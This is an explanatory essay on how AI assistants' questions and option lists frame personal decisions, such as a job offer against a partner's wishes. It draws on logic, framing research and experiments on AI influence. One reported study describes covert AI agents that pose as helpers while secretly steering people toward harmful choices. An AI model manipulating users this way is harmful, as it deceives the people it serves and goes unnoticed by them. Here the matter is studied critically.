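# How AI assistants frame the choices people reflect on

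## What a question settles before anyone answers it

Framing means choosing which parts of a matter another person will consider and how to describe them. Journalists do it when they choose a headline, and doctors do it when they explain a treatment. AI assistants do it whenever they help someone think about a decision, and much of their framing is in the questions they ask. An assistant's question can influence a person without recommending anything, because it determines what the answer will be about.

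Suppose someone gets a better-paid job offer in another city, but their partner doesn't want to move. The person describes the situation to an assistant and asks for help thinking it over. The assistant replies, "Is this about your career or your relationship?"

Asking someone to choose between "career" and "relationship" sorts their concerns before they answer, though the question is a natural one and sounds impartial because it favors neither side. It groups the salary, the new work and the person's ambitions under "career". It treats the partner, who may have a job or a parent nearby, as an aspect of the person's "relationship". The question mentions neither the person's own friends nor the possibility that the employer would allow remote work.

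The assistant could instead have asked, "What would the extra money change for you?" That question prompts the person to picture life on a higher income but leaves out the partner. "How could you make the move work for both of you?" includes the partner, but only as someone to accommodate after the decision, and omits the option of turning the job down. "Do you want security or adventure?" treats the decision as a matter of temperament and leaves out both the partner and the pay. A thoughtful friend might ask any of these. Someone who honestly answered these three questions and the original one, in four separate conversations, could come away with four different accounts of what the decision was about.

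*The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, argues that framing is built into communication because every message has to take one form and not another. The same holds for questions, so it makes little sense to demand that an assistant stop framing. One can still object that a particular frame is bad, and logic and linguistics supply most of the vocabulary for doing so.

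### Questions, dichotomies and poles

Linguists and philosophers who study meaning usually describe a question by the answers it allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* (Cross and Roelofsen, 2026) begins with Charles Hamblin's 1973 idea that a question sets up a choice among the propositions that count as answers to it. In 1984, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof added the requirement that a question's complete answers exclude one another and together cover every possibility. If only Paul and Nina might come to dinner, "Who is coming?" has four complete answers: both, Paul alone, Nina alone, and nobody.

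Here, a question divides the possible answers into groups. A dichotomy is a question that divides them into two groups, called its poles. The option set is all the answers a question presents to a person, such as two words in a sentence or five buttons on a screen. An open question, such as "What is on your mind about the offer?", lists no answers but still has a topic.

As in the dinner example, the job offer has four cases, because the person's career may or may not matter to the decision and the same goes for the relationship. The assistant's question names two of them. The person can reply "both" or "neither", but Cross and Roelofsen point out that these replies have a different status from the listed ones. An either/or question presupposes that one of the listed answers is true, and someone who denies the presupposition is correcting the question, which is harder than answering it. A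 person who came for help because their thoughts were muddled is probably not well placed to do that. The mismatch is larger with more considerations. Five of them, each of which may matter or not, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and an either/or question still names only two.

Written either/or questions are also ambiguous. When someone asks aloud, "Is this about your career or your relationship?", a voice that rises on "career" and falls on "relationship" signals that the listener should pick one. On a screen, the person can read the same words as a yes-or-no question and answer, "No, it's about my mother." If the assistant shows two buttons marked "Career" and "Relationship", the person can no longer read the question that way.

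### How a dichotomy can be false

In *Dichotomies and Types of Debate*, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal strictly defines a dichotomy as the division of a concept A into B and C, which exclude each other and together cover all of A, so that C is simply not-B. In a false dichotomy, the two sides leave something out or can both hold, though the question is worded as if neither were possible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* defines two statements as contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. They are contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false, and subcontraries if they can both be true but cannot both be false. Many pairs, including the one in the assistant's question, fit none of these definitions.

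| Relation | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Example from the job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictories | No | No | "You will accept this offer" / "You will not accept this offer" |
| Contraries | No | Yes | "You will live only in the new city" / "You will live only in the old one" |
| Subcontraries | Yes | No | "Some of your reasons concern money" / "Some of your reasons do not" (given that you have reasons) |
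| None of these | Yes | Yes | "Your career matters here" / "Your relationship matters here" |

Only the first row gives a true dichotomy. In *Two is a Small Number*, Govier (2007) says people often create false ones by mistaking contraries for contradictories, which leaves out the cases in between. For example, they sort others into successes and failures, or winners and losers, when many people are neither. "Will you go or stay?" invites the same mistake, because the person might commute, or try the job for six months while keeping the apartment. The career-or-relationship question has a further fault, because both sides can be true. The person may want the job because the salary would let the couple afford a child.

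The two faults lead to different errors once an assistant starts drawing conclusions. Tomić (2021), in *The Distinction Between False Dilemma and False Disjunctive Syllogism*, distinguishes the false dichotomy, which is a false statement, from the arguments people build on it. If the person replies, "It isn't really about my career," and the assistant concludes that it must be about the relationship, the argument has the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". That form is valid, but the premise may be false, since the person may be thinking of an ailing father. If the person instead replies, "My relationship matters a great deal," and the assistant concludes that the career matters less, the argument has the form "A or B; B; therefore not A". This form is invalid unless A and B exclude each other, and Tomić attributes its appeal to a shift between two senses of "or", one that allows both options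 and one that does not. A designer who reviews an assistant's questions one at a time will catch neither error, because both occur in the turn after the question.

A scale only partly fixes this. If the assistant asks for a number from 0 (all career) to 10 (all relationship), the person can now choose a middle value. But someone who cares enormously about both and someone who cares little about either will both mark 5.

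Govier lists six ways a dichotomy can be false, and the remaining ones also occur in conversations about personal decisions. The terms may be too unclear to divide anything, as in "Is this your head or your heart talking?" Or the matter may not belong on the scale. Govier's example is trying to place a Green party on the left or the right when its purpose is environmental. "Are you being cautious or bold?" has the same problem if someone deciding whether to move once promised their partner never to move again. A middle option would not help, because keeping a promise is not a point between caution and boldness.

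Some questions have no answer yet. Govier compares them to a point of law that has never come before a court. "Deep down, do you want to go or stay?" may be one of them, since people often look for help before they have formed a preference. This seems the most serious case for an assistant that helps people reflect, because the person may make up an answer on the spot and then treat it as a discovery.

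A question can also pass every logical test and still be poor. "Is this about your pension or about something else?" is a true dichotomy but nearly useless. Dascal cites Plato's complaint about dividing the human race into Greeks and everybody else, a division that is complete and exclusive but badly lopsided. Dascal thinks that very few everyday oppositions meet the strict definition of a dichotomy, and that it is more useful to look at what speakers do with them. He uses "dichotomization" for stressing that the poles are incompatible, that nothing lies between them, and that one of them is obviously right. In "de-dichotomization", a speaker loosens the opposition and develops alternatives in between. An assistant can do either with the same pair of words. For example, "Career or relationship, or are the two tangled together?" keeps the poles without implying that the person must choose.

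### Two kinds of framing, and what framing is not

Scholars use "frame" in many senses, which Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, sorts into two kinds. Frames in communication are the words and emphases a speaker chooses, and frames in thought are what an individual sees as relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's. An assistant's designers control only the frames in its communication, and experiments are needed to show how far users' frames in thought follow.

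Druckman also separates two types of effect that researchers often confuse. Equivalency framing describes the same facts in different words, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment, or 200 of 600 patients saved or 400 dead. In the job example, "Taking the job means earning $10,000 more a year" and "Staying means earning $10,000 less" form such a pair. Emphasis framing draws attention to some considerations and leaves others out, as when one newspaper treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety. The career-or-relationship question and the alternatives to it are emphasis framing, as is most of what an assistant does by choosing its questions.

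Two descriptions are equivalency frames only if neither could be true while the other was false. "Your partner wants to stay" and "Your partner refuses to move" fail this test, because the first can be true of a partner who would move if necessary. Druckman raises the same doubt about survey questions that mention "poor people" in one version and "people on welfare" in another, since the groups differ. The order of questions is harder to classify. Asking about the partner's reasons before asking about the job doesn't change the wording of the second question, but Druckman would class the effect as emphasis framing because the earlier question brings in a new consideration. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out that equivalency frames mostly restate quantities, so they work on nearly any topic. A designer can therefore write general rules for them, whereas judging an emphasis frame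 takes some knowledge of the decision.

The two types also raise different objections. If someone would take the job under one wording and refuse it under an equivalent one, the facts don't explain the change, and it is hard to say what the person prefers. But someone who changes their mind after a question about their partner's ailing parent may have an excellent reason, so the objection to an emphasis frame is usually about who selected the considerations and which ones never came up. Flusberg and colleagues defend framing effects in general as sensible responses to messages that convey different information. A friend who says "you'd be giving up $10,000" may well be hinting that the higher salary is the right starting point. That defense depends on the speaker having made such a judgment. An assistant may have produced the phrase out of habit, in which case a listener who takes it as advice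 is mistaken.

People are less likely to challenge a claim that a question presupposes than one an assistant states openly. If the assistant recommends ("You should take it"), openly persuades ("Plenty of couples manage the distance, and you would regret refusing"), or falsely says that the offer expires tomorrow, it has made a claim the person can dispute. A question makes no open claim, but one that poses a false dichotomy still presupposes something false, that the matter comes down to one of two things. The line between framing and false statement is therefore not always clear.

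### Defining the alternatives as a form of power

Political scientists were writing about this long before AI assistants existed. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives the supreme instrument of power, arguing that whoever settles what a political conflict is about has gone a long way toward settling who wins it. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, was a response to colleagues who measured power by looking at who got their way in actual decisions, a method that misses the power to keep an issue from coming up at all. In one of its examples, a professor resolves to attack a college policy at the next faculty meeting, then sits there in silence. No vote takes place, so a researcher who counts votes finds nothing. Similarly, a log of someone's conversation with an assistant will show a free choice between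 the options but omit the remote-work arrangement that neither party mentioned. Bachrach and Baratz, however, were concerned with groups that had interests to protect, while an assistant's choice of question may serve nobody in particular.

### Where assistants do this

Assistants most often frame a choice through clarifying questions, which they ask to learn what a person wants before answering. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who wants a restaurant recommendation and first has to say whether they prefer meat or fish, and somewhere elegant or informal. The first question leaves out vegetarians. Banchio argues that the choice and order of questions matter more than anything the user decides afterward. He grants that the user still makes the final choice, and that the steering is useful when the assistant's aims match the user's. He worries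 about platforms that earn money from advertising or from keeping the conversation going.

Clarifying questions are now a standard component of programming tools. When a task allows several valid approaches, the model in Anthropic's Claude Code can call a tool that shows the user a question with multiple-choice answers. This is especially common in plan mode, where Claude studies a project before changing it. According to Anthropic's *處理批准和使用者輸入*, the Chinese edition of the developer guide, Claude writes both the questions and the options. The developer's application displays them and returns the user's selection, but it cannot add its own questions to that exchange. Developers therefore have no fixed list of the options users will see. Spring (2026), which makes a widely used Java framework, has rebuilt the tool to work with models from OpenAI and Google as well.

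The format of a card can settle whether its options exclude one another. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the instructions for another coding agent, lets the model ask for free text, offer a card on which the user picks exactly one option, or offer a card on which the user may pick several. When the model chooses the single-answer card, it presents the options as mutually exclusive. Both cards always include an "Other" field in case the list is incomplete, but this helps only the people who use it.

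General-purpose assistants often end a reply by offering to do something next, and this also frames the choice. "Would you like me to draft an acceptance email?" offers one option, a step toward taking the job, though the person can decline or ignore it. An offer to list questions for the partner would instead suggest talking to the partner first.

In all these settings the assistant asks questions to help find a restaurant, write a program or draft an email, and the person can judge the result. A reflection agent is an assistant that asks questions to help people think something through, without recommending a decision. Some journaling apps work similarly, replying to a user's entry about the day with a question about it. With these tools, there may be no later result that would reveal a badly chosen question. The person with the job offer could spend half an hour on career versus relationship,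 never discuss remote work, and still feel that the conversation went well.

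## How far an assistant's questions and considerations move people

If someone spends half an hour talking through a choice between a career and a relationship and their thinking doesn't change, they have lost little. The most relevant experiment so far, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), used nearly the same dilemma. It asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on hard personal decisions. Most of the participants first talked to an AI model that was instructed not to recommend anything. The conversations had a moderate, short-lived effect on which values people rated as important to them.

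### A thinking partner that recommends nothing

In each of three rounds, participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. The researchers chose the three requests because each sets personal interests against obligations to others. One came from a person offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, whose partner likes the city they live in now. Another came from an 18-year-old who wants to be a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law to protect the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who has signed a lease two hours away from his family, who rely on him to pay half the rent and care for a younger sibling.

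Rounds one and three involved no AI. In round two, 150 participants, 50 per model, discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The instructions called the model a "thinking partner", named no values, and told it to help people reason while "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". Every conversation opened with the same prewritten message asking for the main things to weigh. Participants then typed whatever they liked. They could move on after five messages and had at most ten minutes.

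The other 50 participants formed the control group. They saw the same screen and "thinking partner" label, but they read a fixed text of about 350 words and could not reply to it. The researchers made this text by merging answers from the same three models, and it only restated considerations already in the request.

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The values fall into four groups. Openness to change (such as independence) and self-enhancement (such as achievement) make up what Schwartz calls personal focus. Conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others) make up social focus. The questionnaire has 57 short portraits of people, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much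 like me"). Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three sets of 19 so that nobody rated the same one twice. They had first checked with 100 other people that the sets gave closely matching results.

Raw ratings would mislead here, because someone who marks 5 for everything has the same priorities as someone who marks 3 for everything. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average rating from their score for each group of values, and then calculated:

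personal focus score = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the number of portraits for each group of values. A score of zero means equal weight on both sides, and a positive score means more weight on personal focus.

All the groups started below zero, on the social side. From round one to round two, the score rose 0.43 points more than in the control group for people who talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 more for Claude and 0.31 more for Gemini. The effect sizes (d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. More than half of the movement came directly from self-enhancement. Uncorrected ratings of concern for others hardly fell,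 so participants seem to have given ambition more weight without caring much less about others.

By the end of round three, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of that narrowing came from the control group, who had only read the text and whose scores drifted toward personal focus throughout the session. People who had talked to a model therefore also ended a little more personally focused than they began.

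Participants' opinions of the models did not reflect any of this. They rated the models on trust, likeability, intelligence and similar qualities, and the average was above the midpoint on every scale. The control group liked its fixed text about as much. Together, the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which could easily be due to chance. The ratings did not cover whether people thought the conversation had changed their priorities, so they don't show that nobody noticed, but they suggest that a company relying on user satisfaction scores would miss this kind of influence.

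The conversations also influenced the advice people wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's text with the messages from their own conversation, and with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same request. The overlap in distinct content words was five to seven percentage points higher with the person's own conversation, and the meaning was closer too. People weren't copying, since the longest shared run averaged about one and a half content words. Advice from different people did not become more alike. The researchers did not score which option the advice favored, so the experiment gives no evidence that advisers who had talked to a model were more likely to tell the person with the job offer to take it.

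### What could have caused the shift

The experiment compares a whole conversation with a whole text, so it can't show which question or emphasis moved people, or whether any single one did. Unlike the text, the conversations let people respond, and they made round two about 3.7 minutes longer. The models could also raise considerations that the request had not mentioned, which the control text deliberately avoided. A participant who shifted may have been reacting to a new consideration, to the extra time to think, or to talking the problem through.

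Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings explain why three companies' models moved people in the same direction. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the values of Western, educated and rich populations, who put relatively more weight on autonomy and achievement. But all three models also had the same instructions and opening message. Perhaps being asked to list considerations leads anyone, human or model, to draw attention to what the person deciding stands to gain. Comparing the models with human thinking partners, or with a model instructed to dwell on obligations, could help separate these explanations.

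It is also unclear how the result carries over to people's own decisions, because the participants were advising strangers and had nothing at stake. Someone with a real job offer may have firmer views and be harder to move. But they may also talk for longer, disclose more and come back the next day, which Rahman and colleagues say could make the influence larger or more lasting.

The effect had faded by round three, but that round used a different request. The experiment therefore shows that the shift did not spread to the next problem, but not whether people would still see the original problem differently if they returned to it. Even a shift that lasts only minutes matters if someone accepts the job in that time, so it is risky for an assistant to end this kind of conversation by asking for a decision.

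### An interviewer that only asks

The models in that experiment offered considerations as well as a chance to talk. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested something closer to pure questioning. They surveyed 2,243 people about whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States legally and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. An AI interviewer had instructions to explore people's reasons with at most three follow-up questions, without leading them. Some respondents answered a closed question with seven options before the interview, and others answered it afterward. For comparison, one group got only the closed question, and another got it with the fixed follow-up "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"

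People who talked to the interviewer first were more supportive of legal status for immigrants, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale, but their answers on tariffs did not differ from other respondents' answers. The immigration result is hard to credit to the AI's follow-up questions because these respondents had also begun with an open question and then read a line inviting them to summarize their views now that they had thought the issue through. No group received a fixed open question first, so the interviewer's effect can't be separated from the effect of starting with an open question.

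When the interview came after the closed question, it made answers less stable. When the closed questions were repeated later in the survey, interviewed respondents were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs, than people who had no follow-up. The fixed "why" question had about half that effect or less. Interviewed respondents' answers also became slightly more extreme, by 0.06 points on immigration and 0.05 on tariffs, on a scale from −3 to 3. The fixed question produced nearly the same shift on immigration and about half as much on tariffs, though neither of its effects was clearly different from zero. Having to give reasons may itself harden opinions a little, whoever asks for them.

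People gave more reasons to the AI interviewer than in response to the fixed question, about 0.75 more per person on immigration. The order of the questions also affected which reasons came up. Supporters of tariffs who began with the interview talked more about protecting jobs, while those who had already answered the closed question talked more about domestic production, though nobody had suggested either reason. Someone with a job offer might likewise describe the decision differently depending on whether an assistant asks "Will you go or stay?" before or after asking about their reasons.

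Instructions to be neutral did not guarantee good questions. Austin and colleagues found that the interviewer broke some part of its instructions in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions in one. Their automated check flagged it for pushing back against respondents in about 5% of interviews, but many of those cases were harmless requests for an example.

### Assistants built to push

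Experiments with assistants built to favor one side give some idea of what larger effects look like. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote without AI. Those who used a biased assistant also leaned toward its side in a later survey.

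Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, ran two later experiments with 2,582 people for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's side. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift, and that suggestions that appeared while people were writing moved them more than ready-made arguments did.

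The researchers' explanation is that people had, in effect, written the biased view themselves, and people tend to adopt opinions they have put into words. If that is right, an assistant's questions could have a similar effect. A person who answers "Is this about your career or your relationship?" with "I suppose it's about my career" has used the assistant's category in their own sentence. This is only an extrapolation, and the evidence from Rahman and colleagues doesn't directly support it, because how much of a model's language people reused did not explain how far their values shifted.

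Moral opinions can also shift, and for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, a chatbot then spent five minutes trying to change the person's mind, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and were 7.0 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison.

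Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot pushed in the same direction, so this tendency could explain its apparent effect. The comparison ratings averaged 5.4 and did not change, but they mixed high and low starting points, so opposite drifts could have canceled out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift toward the middle as the explanation.

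In their comparison condition, which covered the other four acts, people talked to a chatbot about whether they preferred cats or dogs, and their moral opinions didn't change. This shows that a chat about pets doesn't change what people think of nepotism, but it isn't evidence that neutral conversation is harmless in general. The relevant comparison for a reflection agent would be a balanced discussion of nepotism, which the experiment didn't test.

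The largest effects come from agents with a hidden incentive. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants talked to either an honest agent that served their interests or a covert one that posed as an ordinary helper while secretly favoring a harmful option. In the personal conflicts, 42% of choices shifted toward a harmful option with the covert agent, against 13% with the honest one. For purchases, the figure was about 60% with the covert agent, while the paper reports the honest agent's figure as 28% in the results section and 36% in the abstract. Equipping the covert agent with established psychological tactics made it no more effective, so the hidden goal seems to have been enough to shift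 people's choices.

In every group, at least three quarters of the people who talked to the covert agents still found them helpful. Some said, unprompted, that they suspected ulterior motives, but no more than 10% did so in the personal conflicts. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that favorable ratings of models without such motives did not indicate who had shifted.

These studies also use "neutral" in very different ways. The neutral agent in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues tried to benefit its users, and about three in ten choices made with it moved to the best option. That is a good outcome, but the agent still influenced users. A designer who wants an assistant to leave the decision entirely to the user can't treat either that agent or the chatbot that talked about pets as a baseline with no influence.

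### When a model supplies the frames

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting what a problem is about, which designers call problem reframing. If office workers complain about a slow elevator, the problem may be the boredom of waiting, and a more pleasant lobby could solve it. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a null result. In the study, 280 people with design experience were asked to reframe a difficult everyday problem, such as how a growing office can keep having lunch together. Some worked alone. Others used OpenAI's GPT-4o, either by chatting freely, by asking it for finished frames, or by following a nine-step method with its help.

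Fifteen expert designers then rated the results without knowing how anyone had worked. Their ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between frames made with and without the model. Many participants complained that the model's ideas were unoriginal or repetitive. Using it did not measurably reduce people's sense that they were doing the reframing or that the frames were theirs, although the researchers had expected it to.

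The exception was that, among people who used the model, those who scored well on a short quiz about reframing produced more novel frames than novices and felt more in control. Shin and colleagues conclude that the model widened the gap between the two groups. The evidence is limited, because only 18 of the people who worked alone counted as experts, too few to rule out a similar gap without the model. A widening gap is still a plausible concern for a reflection agent, since people who seek help because they don't know how to think about a decision are more like the novices than the experts.

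This null result concerns the quality of people's frames and how people felt. The researchers did not measure whether the frames moved toward the model's, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments in which models changed opinions. A person could feel fully in charge and produce a frame as good as any other, yet still have taken it from the model. The sample was also too small to reliably detect effects below medium size. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the finding about quality may no longer hold.

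### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have varied only the poles an assistant offers, for example by asking "career or relationship?" instead of "security or adventure?" about the same decision. The closest is *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which varied the values a chatbot stressed while keeping its facts the same.

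In one experiment, 336 Americans said whether they wanted defense spending to go up or down, exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot, and then answered again. One chatbot was neutral. Another favored cuts, giving the same budget information but stressing what the money could do for education and health care. A third framed the facts in favor of higher spending. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the other two moved preferences toward the position they favored. But about a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favored cuts hardened their original position, as did more than half of liberals who talked to the one that favored increases.

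This is emphasis framing in Druckman's sense. It suggests that the choice of considerations can influence people even when every fact is accurate, and that people may resist a frame that clashes with their values. But Wise and colleagues instructed the two framed chatbots to steer people, and a chatbot that argues for a conclusion gives users a position to resist. A question that offers a badly chosen pair of alternatives may not provoke the same resistance. The figures also leave out 178 of the 514 people recruited, some because they never reached six messages. If people who disliked their chatbot's frame were more likely to quit, the figures would overstate the effect.

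An experiment on the pair of options a question offers could be much simpler. An assistant would ask half of a group of people with job offers "Is this about your career or your relationship?" and the other half "Do you want security or adventure?" Both halves would get the same instructions and no further suggestions. The researchers would then compare which considerations people raised, what they chose, and whether they still saw the decision in the same terms a week later.

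## Deciding whether to ask and whether to offer options

An assistant has to decide whether to offer a pair of options at all before it chooses which pair to offer, such as "career or relationship" or "security or adventure". When someone asks for help thinking over a job offer, the assistant can immediately set out what people in that position usually weigh. It can also ask a question, either an open one or a closed one that lists possible answers.

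Researchers have mostly judged clarifying questions by whether they improve the assistant's answer. But a question also affects the person, who may think harder because of it or read the answer less carefully afterward.

### The case for asking

The usual reason for asking is that people leave things out. Someone who writes "Should I take a job in another city?" hasn't mentioned whether they have children or what they earn now, and may not realize that either fact would change the advice. Doctors face the same problem, and they train in drawing out details that patients don't volunteer.

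*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which people discussed their own health questions with an AI model. In the largest, 130 people used two chatbots in random order. One was Google's unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked a question in about 10% of its first replies. The other, which the researchers had trained to seek details, did so in about 96%. People found the detail-seeking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they did not clearly prefer it for future use and rated the two about equally easy to use. It also had a different screen layout, which may explain part of its advantage, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone ended up with more accurate information.

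They had chosen that layout, with questions in one column and a provisional answer in another, because of an earlier failure. In one of the smaller studies, a chatbot placed its questions in or after long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". In another small study, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering to one that answered immediately. When an assistant adds a question to the end of a long answer, people may therefore not reply to it.

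Questions can also improve a person's own reasoning. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that people were better at spotting faulty logic when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question than when it stated it. That study used arguments with a right answer, while Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni studied a personal decision in *Thinking Assistants* (2023). They asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more to them for the next five years. Some wrote their thoughts in a blank text box. Others talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or combined questions with relevant information.

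Raters who didn't know which condition each text came from counted the reasons and strategies in it. People who talked to the chatbot that combined questions with information produced more reasons and strategies than people in any other condition. Some of those who got only questions found them hard to answer and complained that they "weren't really going anywhere". The groups did not differ in how deeply people said they had thought.

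The experiment supports informed questions over bare ones, but its task posed a dichotomy that was probably false. In an example from Park and colleagues, the chatbot repeated the dichotomy by asking whether the person found more joy in professional milestones or put personal time and relationships first. Someone could score well by listing six arguments for success without considering whether they could have both.

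Asking is also not always better than a good guess. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested systems that ask up to five questions before explaining a problem, to learn whether the user would like, say, humor or formal definitions. They scored replies on a scale where 0 matches a reply written with no knowledge of the user's preferences and 100 matches one written with full knowledge. Their own system scored between 77 and 87 on four sets of problems, but a reply written for the average user, without any questions, scored between 72 and 82. A small language model that decided for itself what to ask scored only 18 to 31. Bose and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences made the reply fit worse than a generic one.

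These tests used simulated users and concerned the style of an explanation. The average person's taste is a decent guide to style, but a much worse guide to whether someone should move away from their partner. When someone asks for an explanation of compound interest, though, an assistant would often do better to answer, state its assumptions, and let the person correct them.

### People check less after answering questions

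*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after someone answers a clarifying question. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or planning a weekend in New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference the task left open. One part of the lock decision was installation, which had to happen within a week, but participants could fit the lock themselves or pay someone to do it.

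Half the participants received the assistant's answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions, each about a different part of the decision. Both questions offered two options, and each option came with a drawback. For instance, fitting the lock yourself meant it would be "your problem if the door sticks". The assistant didn't ask about the third part of the decision.

Everyone then read an answer of about 200 words, with a paragraph on each part. The researchers had prepared these paragraphs so that, of the three answers each person saw, one met every requirement and two broke one requirement each. For people who had answered questions, one fault was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it hadn't. The faulty answers still respected people's stated preferences. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for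 doing so with a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the fault by comparing them with the answer.

People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the answer, against 81 seconds for the others. The difference also appeared when the answer was correct, so it wasn't just that the others were busy with errors. They also accepted more answers without asking for any change:

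| The assistant's answer | Accepted with no questions beforehand | Accepted after two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty (all) | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty on a point the assistant had asked about | – | 60% |
| Faulty on a point it had not asked about | – | 43% |

The questions raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of faulty answers by 13. Overall, people seem to have become more willing to accept any answer without becoming worse at telling good answers from bad. The exception was on the points they had been asked about, where the gap between accepting correct and faulty answers was 16 percentage points, compared with 33 where the assistant had asked nothing. Zheng and colleagues did not test these gaps directly, but they found that people who had answered questions were significantly more likely to accept a fault on a point the assistant had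 asked about than on one it hadn't. They were also less likely to name the fault when they wrote back (23% against 37%).

Three of the other differences weren't statistically significant and could be due to chance. People who had answered questions named 30% of the faults, compared with 38% for the others, and later reported having noticed 40% rather than 50%. They also opened the sources behind the answer slightly less often.

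People rated the assistant's questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Those who had answered them felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale), were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9), and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Their satisfaction was partly justified, because the answers did fit their preferences better. They asked for changes for reasons of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions.

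The drop in checking may occur because people feel that they and the assistant have settled a topic by discussing it, or because they see their own choice reflected in a paragraph and skim the rest. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the people who got no questions also got answers that ignored their preferences. A third group that got no questions but received answers matching their preferences would have helped. The distinction matters less for a designer, since an assistant that asks a question normally uses the reply.

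Participants had nothing at stake. Someone with a real job offer would presumably read more carefully, but could still make the same mistake. Suppose the person mentions early on that their lease runs until June. The assistant asks, "Would you rather move quickly or take your time?", the person says "quickly", and the assistant drafts a timeline with a move in April. The timeline reflects what they said they wanted, so they may not notice that it conflicts with the lease. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should run extra checks on the points they have asked the user about.

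### What a list does to the answers

Survey researchers have compared open and closed questions for decades. In one of the clearest demonstrations, *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987), Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked some Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked others to choose among four problems that people rarely named: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The closed question also invited people to name a different problem if they preferred.

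About 2% of people asked the open question mentioned any of the four issues. When the question listed those issues as options, 60% chose one of them, and public schools alone accounted for 32%. A reader who saw only the closed results would have concluded that schools were a leading national worry.

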